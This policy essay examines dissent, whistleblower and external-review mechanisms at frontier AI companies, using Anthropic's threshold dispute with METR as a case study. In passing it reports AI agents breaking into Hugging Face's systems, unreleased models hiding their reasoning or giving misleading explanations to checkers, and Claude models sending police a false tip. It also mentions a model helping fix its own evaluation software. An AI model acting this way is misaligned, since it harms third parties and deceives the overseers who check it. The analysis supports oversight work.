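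Anthropic must get an external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model past a specified threshold and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. They have 30 days to comment and may publish anything except confidential details. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review at any time, but staff cannot request one. Staff can point out that the public version leaves out something important, but since July Anthropic has had to show the complete report to only 200 employees, rather than to everyone with ordinary clearance. The company said some of the information was too sensitive to share that widely as its workforce grew.

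In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). If that part is the research threshold, the external review is now required for any heavily redacted report.

Anthropic has a more developed procedure for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff can report a possible breach, by name or anonymously, to either the Responsible Scaling Officer or an executive who does not report to that officer. Anthropic promises to investigate, keep a record and protect the person from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly account of all reports, including those that investigators did not substantiate. If a complaint is about the officer, staff must be able to send it to a director.

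The weakness is that the officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation". An employee may claim that a decision broke the policy, and the person who approved the decision may reply that the policy allows it. An outside firm checks once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

Anthropic runs its anonymous channel through NAVEX, an outside reporting service, according to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. AIWI also noted that the first published version of the policy covered only the safety framework and left other misconduct to policies that Anthropic had not made public. In March 2026, Anthropic published an update that added more ways to report and let staff ask informally whether something would be a violation.

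### OpenAI

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs, and top executives can approve or reject its advice. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, which a dissenter could use to argue against it. The company documents the group's reasoning, but the framework does not call for a signed minority opinion.

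The Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, sits above the executives. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was one of its first members but left in 2024. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked on AI testing for the US government, joined in September 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation's announcement of his appointment describes the committee as governing safety practices across the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed OpenAI's move to a more commercial structure, wrote that the committee can "supposedly" halt the release of a model. If it can, an engineer could stop a launch by persuading its members, but the framework gives engineers no right to be heard by them.

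OpenAI staff who think the company has broken its framework can use its Raising Concerns Policy, which it published in October 2024. They can go to a manager, the legal or personnel departments, or an anonymous hotline, and OpenAI promises not to retaliate.

These arrangements were changing in 2026. In July OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August. The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up the Preparedness team, which tested whether its models could help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack, and moved the work into other groups. Goryachev (2026) relayed that report in *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team* and blamed the company's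 plans to sell shares. If the Financial Times report is correct, the people best placed to object to a test result no longer have a common manager who could take the objection to the executives.

OpenAI also published a separate document in May 2026 explaining how it meets new laws, but it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

### Google DeepMind and Meta

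The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for a response plan when a model comes close to a dangerous capability. Internal councils review and approve the plan, and one of them, the AGI Safety Council, also periodically checks how the framework is working.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 gives release decisions to a leadership team. Researchers and a panel of reviewers from different fields assess the remaining risk, and the leaders then approve the release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards.

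Both documents explain who reviews and who approves, but neither describes how an employee could appeal if an objection is rejected. Staff at the two companies must therefore rely more on general company policies and the law.

### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train the largest models. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties, including giving certain employees an anonymous way to report a danger or a breach of the Act. They must update the employee every month on their response and report to their officers and directors every quarter. The Act thus requires Google and Meta to have a channel similar to the one Anthropic set up voluntarily.

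SB 53 covers some disputed judgements as well as broken rules. An employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but does not have to be right. An employee who is punished has to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, to the same high standard that federal agencies have to meet, that it would have done the same anyway.

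The Act has two large gaps. Its special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so a researcher on another team who notices a problem has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The protection also covers only reports to managers, colleagues with power to act, the state attorney general and federal authorities, not reports to journalists or outside researchers.

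New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents quickly. Its sponsors included whistleblower protection in an early draft but removed it. Employees in New York can use the state's general labour law, which also protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Employers must acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months, and an employer who punishes the reporter must prove it had another reason. An employee can go public if the authorities fail to act or if the danger is imminent. But the directive protects reports of breaches of law, so it offers less to an engineer who thinks a lawful release is reckless. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for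 general-purpose AI addresses that situation more directly, because it lists letting staff challenge decisions about serious risks among the signs of a healthy company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. Google DeepMind is based in London, and British law protects employees who reasonably believe they are revealing a danger to anyone's health or safety.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect employees who report dangers to the public as well as breaches of law, and would stop companies from requiring them to waive that protection.

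Anthropic circulated a different bill in 2026. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin objected that it would cancel most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York, including requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents. If it cancelled all of SB 53, that would include the law's whistleblower rules. Under the same draft, the government could stop a company from training a model only by persuading a federal court that the risk was imminent, and the order would lapse after 45 days. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei answered his critics by pointing out that Anthropic had supported SB 53 and delayed a model at a real cost to itself.

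The table sorts the channels by the protection each one offers.

| Channel | Protection | Does it cover a disputed judgement? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: criticism of a Risk Report | Right to speak | Yes |
| Anthropic: non-compliance report | Right to speak, with a company promise against reprisal | Only if the judgement broke a rule |
| Anthropic: external review | Independent review | Yes, but staff cannot order one |
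| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | Power to refuse | Yes, but the officer works under the chief executive |
| OpenAI: Raising Concerns Policy | Right to speak, with a company promise against reprisal | Mainly broken rules |
| OpenAI: Safety and Security Committee | Power to refuse | Yes, but staff have no right of appeal to it |
| SB 53 | Right to speak and legal protection | Yes, if the danger is catastrophic |
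| EU whistleblower directive | Right to speak and legal protection | Mainly breaches of law |

Under the NRC's procedure, a single employee could require a panel to examine their argument, but no frontier AI company gives ordinary employees that right.

### How staff have taken disagreements outside

In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The same month, Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and released people from the agreements.

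In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously. The signatories asked companies to stop using agreements to silence people about risk, to create an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to tolerate open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish anyone who published confidential information about risks after every other route had failed.

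Some of these requests have been met. Anthropic now promises in its policy that its contracts will not stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly, and SB 53 requires an anonymous internal channel. No company has accepted the last request, and SB 53 does not require it.

Another letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed in July 2026. In September Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic, publicly agreed. Davis, in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*, quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and as saying that Anthropic was trying its best but was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. Weeks later Davis still described him as a team lead, so at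 least one senior employee could contradict his company's optimism without losing his job.

But Hubinger was giving an opinion, not revealing documents. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. A spokesperson said an investigation had "confirmed that these individuals mishandled sensitive information", according to Common Dreams' *Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers*. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said they looked like whistleblowers and promised to demand an explanation.

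OpenAI did not disclose what the researchers had shared or with whom, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were exposing a danger or being careless with trade secrets. Even if they were exposing a danger, the law may not have protected them, because SB 53 does not cover disclosures to an outside safety organisation, even by employees who work on safety. Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals showed the danger of leaving AI companies to regulate themselves. He works with AI whistleblowers and so has a side in the dispute, but his argument does not depend on the three researchers being right. Their colleagues now know that sharing information outside the company can lead to dismissal, but not whether the company would have listened to a stronger internal case.

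In November, Mills (2026) reported on conversations with more than two dozen sources in Axios's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They described unreleased models that hid how they reached their answers, or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people checking them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reported that some wanted the companies to stop training new models, and some feared that executives would put profit before safety. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* reported that both researchers and executives were divided.

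Axios did not name its two dozen sources, who may be a small minority at companies with thousands of employees. That is still a lot of people to take the same worry to a reporter when their employers have formal channels. The AI companies do not publish how many internal objections they receive, so outsiders cannot tell whether these people tried those channels first.

In reply to Axios, OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that might slow releases, and Anthropic said that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei announced six days later that Anthropic had postponed training its next model from November to January and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Staff pressure may have contributed, but the Axios article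 is unlikely to have caused the delay, because a six-week postponement takes more than six days to plan.

### Auditors and evaluators from outside

On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that they agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Such auditors normally check whether a company follows its own controls, so the accord mainly helps detect broken rules. A board committee could also hear a disputed judgement if someone brought it forward, as OpenAI's committee already can.

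Trump then created a Super Intelligence Force to oversee AI. In October the administration told AI companies to notify anyone affected by incidents involving their models and to fix the problems, according to the Russian-language outlet The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. Anthropic had earlier admitted that Claude models had, among other things, sent police a false tip about a murder and filled in 20 visa applications on a State Department website. The instruction covers harm to outsiders and gives staff no new way to object.

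Amodei's pledge on 12 September to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic may matter more to dissenters. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to thezvi, Anthropic repeated the pledge in its share filing but treated the rest of Amodei's plan to slow AI development as something the whole industry would have to do together. In the post that announced the delay, Amodei asked for a law that would give evaluators "employee-like access", in Mathur's summary, and let regulators block training as well as releases. That goes well beyond the bill Anthropic had been circulating earlier in the autumn.

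METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has publicly questioned the method behind one of Anthropic's Risk Reports while accepting its conclusion that the risk was low, thezvi noted. An evaluator working inside the company could also ask the staff who wrote the report which colleagues had objected, and why. The pledges do not give that evaluator any power to stop a release, but they could still help someone like the three OpenAI researchers, because an employee could explain a concern to an independent expert without sending confidential material outside the company. That would depend on evaluators being free to talk to any employee in private, and on the company being unable to end their access because it disliked what they wrote.

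## Whether these mechanisms would work where AI experts disagree

The argument for giving employees of AI companies the right to an independent review, as NRC engineers have, rests on five claims about the companies:

1. Some people understand the disputed question and had no part in the decision.
2. Both sides can say exactly what they disagree about.
3. A standard exists against which someone can judge the claim.
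4. An employee can object without damaging their career.
5. A named official must answer the objection in writing.

If all five are true, a company can copy the NRC's procedure and expect it to catch some mistakes that managers would otherwise let through. No organisation meets all five perfectly. Naval Reactors has no reviewers outside its director's office, and in 2015 about a third of NRC staff thought that using the formal procedures harmed a career. Both organisations' procedures still had some value, so the case for an AI company copying them depends on how far it would fall short of meeting all five.

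### Reviewers from a divided field

Engineers who argue about a flood wall accept the same physics, but AI researchers disagree about more basic things. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts whose views fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent they cannot control. Although 78% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are. The sample is too small to represent the whole field, but the result matters for choosing a panel, because reviewers may misjudge an argument the first time they encounter it.

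Experts also differ widely about how much AI will speed up its own development. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites research, based on interviews with AI researchers, which suggested that the pace could rise by a factor of 2 to 20. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to the blogger Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR, the non-profit that tests AI models, had not expected a substantial speed-up either, until its staff measured a factor of about 1.9 at Anthropic that autumn.

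Suppose 70% of the qualified reviewers belong to one camp, and everyone on a panel votes with their camp. A panel of three chosen at random would side with the larger camp 78% of the time. Two such panels, given the same case, would reach opposite rulings about a third of the time (2 × 0.78 × 0.22), so a dissenter who lost could reasonably blame the random choice of reviewers.

Reviewers' conclusions do not always match their general views on AI risk. METR works on catastrophic risks, yet twice in 2026 it agreed with Anthropic that the research abilities of Anthropic's models posed a low risk. In November Zvi, who thinks runaway AI progress would probably kill everyone, accepted Anthropic's judgement on biological weapons and tentatively accepted that misaligned behaviour posed a low risk. He objected only to the company's judgement on automated research. A reviewer's general outlook seems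 to matter less when the question is narrow.

Reviewers' independence is harder to arrange. Anthropic's Alignment Stress Testing team criticises each capability assessment before the executives decide, but its members work for the company. Reviewers who own shares in their employer may also lose money if their ruling delays a release. A panel limited to the 200 employees who must see Anthropic's complete Risk Report might consist mostly of people who had worked on the model.

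Even the testing tools are not fully independent of the models they test. Anthropic disclosed that, under time pressure, it had used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to repair the software that evaluated that same model. It thought the risk was small in that case, but warned that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its threshold for automating AI research was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic had written tests to rule this out, reasoning that a model that failed them could not be so capable. Opus 4.6 passed most of them. In one test, the model had to make a piece of code run faster, and Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speed-up would take a human expert about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 achieved 190-fold with Anthropic's standard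 scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools, and 427-fold with an experimental one.

Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 had a better than 50% chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to its scaffold and tools. Anthropic later put a similar question about Claude Mythos Preview to 18 people.

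| Could it replace an entry-level researcher? | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Already | 2 | 1 |
| Likely, or even odds, within three months | 3 | 4 |
| Neither | 11 | 13 |

Anthropic contacted the five people who had given the more worrying answers about Opus 4.6, partly because some of their other answers were inconsistent with these. It concluded that they had either had a different or easier threshold in mind, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 respondents believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

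METR reviewed Anthropic's case between 6 March and 27 April and learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question again. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives a more accurate result: 15 people put the chance below 50%, and one did not say. METR also thought the survey told readers little about the risk. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as below 50%, so the result would have been the same whether all 16 people thought the chance was 45% or 1%. The survey's title mentioned the safety level that a positive answer might trigger, and one heading referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see".

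METR nevertheless agreed that the model was not close to automating research. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a risky field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence.

The staff survey soon became even less useful. In October employees told METR in informal polls that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR estimated that the company as a whole was progressing at about twice its old pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answer them with little thought and because a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do.

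### Stating the dispute

By the time Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, it had replaced this threshold with one based on whether AI had doubled the pace of progress. A model would also cross the new threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic revised the wording again in July. If an employee had objected in February to the finding on Opus 4.6, a slow panel would not have ruled before Anthropic replaced the threshold in dispute.

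The dispute also became sharper. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models it had in July were below the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zvi reported that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that on her reading of the evidence the threshold "has already been crossed". A few days later Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and again concluded that it had not crossed the threshold.

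Part of this disagreement is about what to count. METR estimated that progress was running at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the whole acceleration counts, the figure is 1.9, just short of double. If only AI's share counts, it is

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

Anthropic wrote in its assessment of Mythos Preview that it cared about the model's contribution to the pace, not the company's overall speed. But the measurement cannot show which figure the policy means, just as a better earthquake study could not have shown which standard Diablo Canyon had to meet.

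The two sides may also have different models in mind. METR's estimate covered an unreleased system called Model 4, while Mythos 5.2 is a variant of the earlier Model 3, according to Zvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He still thought Anthropic could not be confident in its finding after METR's report. An objector would therefore have to say whether the claim was about the model on sale or about everything the company used internally. The NRC has the panel and the dissenter agree on a written summary of issues, which would help here by revealing such differences before anyone argued about the answer.

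### Judging it against a standard

A written threshold at least gives a panel something to interpret. The policy that applied to Opus 4.6 had no formal threshold for cyberattack abilities, although the model had reached the top of all Anthropic's cyber tests. An employee who thought those abilities were too dangerous could have questioned the tests, but could not have claimed that the model had exceeded a threshold.

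Anthropic's thresholds also don't specify which side prevails when the evidence is consistent with both. Anthropic wrote that the Mythos Preview survey was consistent with the model not being a replacement for a researcher. Zvi thought Anthropic should instead have asked whether the survey ruled out the possibility that it was. Five of the 18 people surveyed had said the model already was one or might soon be, so the survey ruled out very little. Thiokol's engineers faced the same reversed burden of proof before the Challenger launch, when they were asked to show that launching was unsafe.

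In February Anthropic found a partial way around the problem. It described the model as being in a "gray zone" and decided to write a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, which crossing the threshold would have required. Since the company already met the required security standard, the formal finding made little practical difference that month. It would matter more now. By the time Anthropic reaches the current threshold, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

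### Safety for the dissenter, and an answer

Anthropic's treatment of the five survey respondents shows how a company can lose dissent without punishing anyone. Colleagues sent direct messages only to the people whose answers implied a high risk, and afterwards none of the five counted as disagreeing. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It noted that employees may feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than in a survey. Anthropic would have avoided most of the problem by recording the first and final answers, with reasons for any change.

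Dissenters are difficult to protect formally when they are paid partly in shares. A federal engineer who files a dissent risks a poor rating or a lost promotion, but an AI employee may risk much more money. A promise not to retaliate offers little protection if the company's agreements let it withhold shares from critics, as OpenAI's did until 2024. An employer would have to remove such terms before staff could trust its dissent procedure.

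In 2025, Anthropic proposed that the law should require AI companies to describe how employees can raise concerns about the content of a safety framework and about whether the company follows it, and how the company protects those employees from retaliation. Concerns about content would include an employee's view that a threshold was in the wrong place. The proposal did not say that anyone had to answer the concerns.

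A duty to answer in writing would be the easiest of the five conditions to meet. When METR published its findings in November, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied the same day. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, defended the company's decision to remove evidence from the public version, and promised an analysis of where Anthropic stood relative to its policy. An employee who made the same argument internally, however, would have no right to a reply.

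### The dispute under a DPO-style review

If an Anthropic researcher had filed a dissent against the Opus 4.6 finding on 10 February, shortly after the release, a panel could have read the questionnaire, talked to the respondents and quickly settled whether the survey supported the published claim. It could then have given an opinion on whether the model met the threshold, and would probably have agreed with the company. METR reached the same mixed result, as did the NRC panel on the Palo Verde generator.

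METR also objected that the threshold was based on the wrong thing. Progress could speed up enormously without full automation if AI systems did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the research direction. A panel that had to apply the threshold could not have acted on that objection and would have had to pass it to the board.

METR took 36 business days. A ruling would have come by about 11 March under the NRC's new targets, or in mid-August under its old goal of 135 business days. Neither ruling would have affected the release. If AI progressed at twice its earlier pace, about as much development would happen in 135 business days as used to happen in a year.

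The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had made the original finding, would also have made the ruling and could have rejected the panel's advice. To meet even the NRC's standard of independence, a company would need to send appeals to its board or, at Anthropic, to the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### Under a separate technical authority

A technical authority would have changed the result in February if, like the Navy's submarine safety program, it had refused approval when evidence was missing. Anthropic had set scores below which it could easily conclude that a model had not crossed the threshold, and Opus 4.6 had roughly reached them. The authority could have treated the threshold as crossed until Anthropic produced better evidence. That would have delayed the release by a few days at most, because Anthropic published the sabotage report by 10 February. The same rule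 would have been much more disruptive in November, because METR's best estimate was almost exactly at the threshold.

Anthropic's nearest equivalent was the Responsible Scaling Officer, but an employee who disagreed with the company's finding on Mythos Preview would have been appealing to the person whose judgement it was based on. Anthropic wrote that the finding came from the officer's own dealings with employees and observations of research, and admitted that it was "inherently difficult" to make the basis for it clear to others.

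A separate authority could decide on the day a decision is needed, and only an executive or board senior to both sides could overrule it. But one person's view would then replace an argument among many. Where experts are divided into camps, whoever appoints the authority largely chooses the answer. The Navy avoids most of this problem because its warrant holders apply specifications that engineers agree on.

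### Under a weighted range of views

A study modelled on seismic hazard analysis would give each credible estimate a weight. The table applies invented weights to METR's central estimate and the two ends of its wider range, 1.3 and 3. It keeps AI's share of the acceleration at 80%.

| Pace compared with before | Weight | Pace if only AI's share counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.24 |
| 1.9 | 0.6 | 1.72 |
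| 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.60 |
| **Weighted mean** | | **1.80** |

The mean is 2.0, exactly at the threshold, if the whole acceleration is counted, and 1.8 if only AI's share is counted. To raise the 1.8 to 2, the highest estimate would need a weight of about 0.43, with the extra weight taken from the middle one. Cotra and Anthropic could argue about whether that weight is reasonable, which would be better than arguing about whether the officer's impression was right.

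The study could also include critics of the measurement. METR itself warned that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check and may exaggerate real progress. It also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Each doubt could become a branch with a lower figure. A person who thinks the threshold itself is mistaken would have no branch, just as Michael Peck would have had none.

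METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October, and Anthropic finished training Models 3 and 4 in roughly that period. A full study of each model would therefore always be out of date. The company could instead commission one study of the earlier pace and of how to estimate AI's share, then apply it to each new model's scores within days. Executives would still decide how to act on the result, including whether to use the mean or the most likely figure. By paying for the study, the company would also have some influence over who set the weights.

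### Copy the procedure now, or write the standards first

Some of the mistakes that a review catches have nothing to do with deep disagreements among experts. Anyone outside the survey team who read the follow-up messages would have noticed the missing sixteenth answer. People who want companies to adopt a dissent procedure now can say that catching such mistakes is reason enough to do so. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi thought that Anthropic had been right to release the model but that its process was breaking down. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) includes formal dissent mechanisms, protected channels and stronger whistleblower protection, alongside emergency protocols, among the reporting arrangements it proposes for a government-led project to build advanced AI.

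Staff could use the procedure to stall work they oppose on principle, which is a real risk at companies where some employees want to stop training new models altogether. The NRC limits this risk by screening cases, refusing repeated issues and normally letting work continue during a review. As a result, a tactical dissent takes up reviewers' time without holding up a licence, but a sound dissent doesn't stop the work during the review either.

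An experimental rule at Anthropic may allow a compromise in which a short review of a narrow objection adds no delay. Staff may not use a new flagship model to help develop more powerful ones for the first 14 days after its training, although safety research is exempt, according to The Geek's *Создатели Claude отложили обучение новой нейросети из-за опасений за безопасность*. Such a review could finish in that period, which contains ten business days, since the NRC's two trial cases under its faster process took 7.5 on average.

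The argument for writing standards first is that without them a panel's ruling is only another opinion and a company can change the threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly criticized OpenAI's proposals for federal regulation for specifying the legal structure in much more detail than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the institutions that would make the assessments.

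Anthropic has changed the warning threshold for one of its biology tests. In the trial, experts using a model wrote a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus, and graders counted up to 18 critical mistakes. Anthropic originally said that an average below 4.5 would be an important warning. After consulting experts, it lowered the figure to 1.8 because it thought this better reflected the difficulties people would meet in a real laboratory. The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, which is above both thresholds. But a more capable model whose group averaged 3 would trigger the warning under the old threshold and not under the new one, and nobody outside the company had to agree to the change.

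Standards do not last long in AI, however. Opus 4.6 passed so many of the research tests that Anthropic said they no longer helped to rule out the threshold, and the company stopped using some of them. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could not yet help enough with novel biological and chemical weapons to cross another threshold, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models (Anthropic). A company that refused to hear dissent until it had lasting standards might never hear any. It could start with a rule that it will set each figure before seeing the results and record any objection to a later change.

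### Outside reviewers and secret evidence

ARI (2026), a policy group, wants the federal government to hold every large developer's safety framework to minimum national standards. The best argument for relying on outsiders is that in November METR, which had no product to release, doubted Anthropic's conclusion that its models were below the research threshold. Anthropic's own staff, reviewers and executives had placed them there.

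METR could do this only because Anthropic invited it. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the Opus 4.6 review but did not use it, and METR wants future agreements to let the company remove only confidential details. In November Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR describes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). McCandlish argued that explaining the cause of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, and so make the danger worse. The NRC gave a similar reason for withholding parts of its study of dam failures, and outsiders had the same difficulty judging that reason. An internal panel could read everything, but the public could not check its ruling any better than it can check METR's.

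A government assessor might see the evidence without being obligated to the company. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they would not depend on money from AI developers. Cleared federal agencies would make the final decision. According to the proposal, this arrangement would add time and cost.

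ARI wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. Without a stated standard, a company whose release the government had blocked could not show that it had met the test, and a government official who disagreed could not show that it had failed. The changes at the NRC since 2025 also suggest that an outside regulator may not stay independent of a president who wants the industry to grow.

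### Delay and false reassurance

Opponents of formal dissent can argue that it may not improve decisions, which is a stronger objection than that it is slow. The February decision on Opus 4.6 already had most of what a reformer would ask for. One team wrote the assessment, another criticised it, Anthropic consulted outside experts, and two named executives decided. The finding still rested on a survey that could not support it. A dissent panel might only have given the company one more document to show investors and regulators.

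In this view, a company that says it has considered every objection is more dangerous than one known to have no procedure, because outsiders scrutinize it less. Zvi wrote in November that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel, although he thought its decisions were usually good. If that is right, more procedure would mostly add data and do little to change how Anthropic decides.

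How much a procedure misleads readers depends on what the company publishes. Readers learn almost nothing from a press release stating that reviewers examined all concerns. They would learn a good deal from the number of dissents, the questions in dispute and the panel's vote, and publishing these would reveal few company secrets. METR's two reviews were not falsely reassuring, because they separated the company's conclusion from the evidence for it.

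The objection that reviews take too long is more serious when a rival may release first. The calculation of how long to wait for a dissent still applies, but the harm from each day's delay now includes whatever a less careful competitor does with the lead. That harm is easy to exaggerate, and the executives who estimate it have an interest in releasing on schedule. Anthropic nonetheless postponed its next training run by at least six weeks in November, which suggests that a company can accommodate a review of two or three weeks.

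### Staff who think a safeguard is too strict

A dissent procedure must also be open to employees who think the company is being too careful, as the NRC's was to Ralph Architzel when he objected to its rules on debris. No public record describes a formal dissent of this kind at an AI company, but an employee could have grounds for one. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs meant to block dangerous requests. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company said it had temporarily set a wider safety margin against attempts to get round its safeguards while it worked to reduce the number of harmless requests that the classifiers block by mistake. Those might include requests from a security engineer who needs the model to find flaws in their own company's software.

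A panel could judge that complaint more easily than the dispute about the research threshold. Suppose 100 out of 10 million requests come from attackers. A strict setting stops 95 of them but blocks 1% of the harmless requests, or about 100,000. A looser setting stops 90 attackers and blocks 50,000 harmless requests, so it lets through 50,000 more harmless requests and five more attacks. Reviewers could check those counts within days by testing both settings on recorded requests.

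Commercial pressure favours an employee who argues that a safeguard is too strict, because blocked customers complain and may leave, so this dissenter is less likely to need protection. The company would still gain from applying the same rules to both kinds of objection. If it heard only objections that its safeguards were too weak, staff who found them too strict would have reason to call the process rigged, while a procedure that heard only complaints about strictness would become another way to speed up a release. For either kind of objection, the panel could report the trade-off, but the executives would have to decide how much harm one more successful attack might do.
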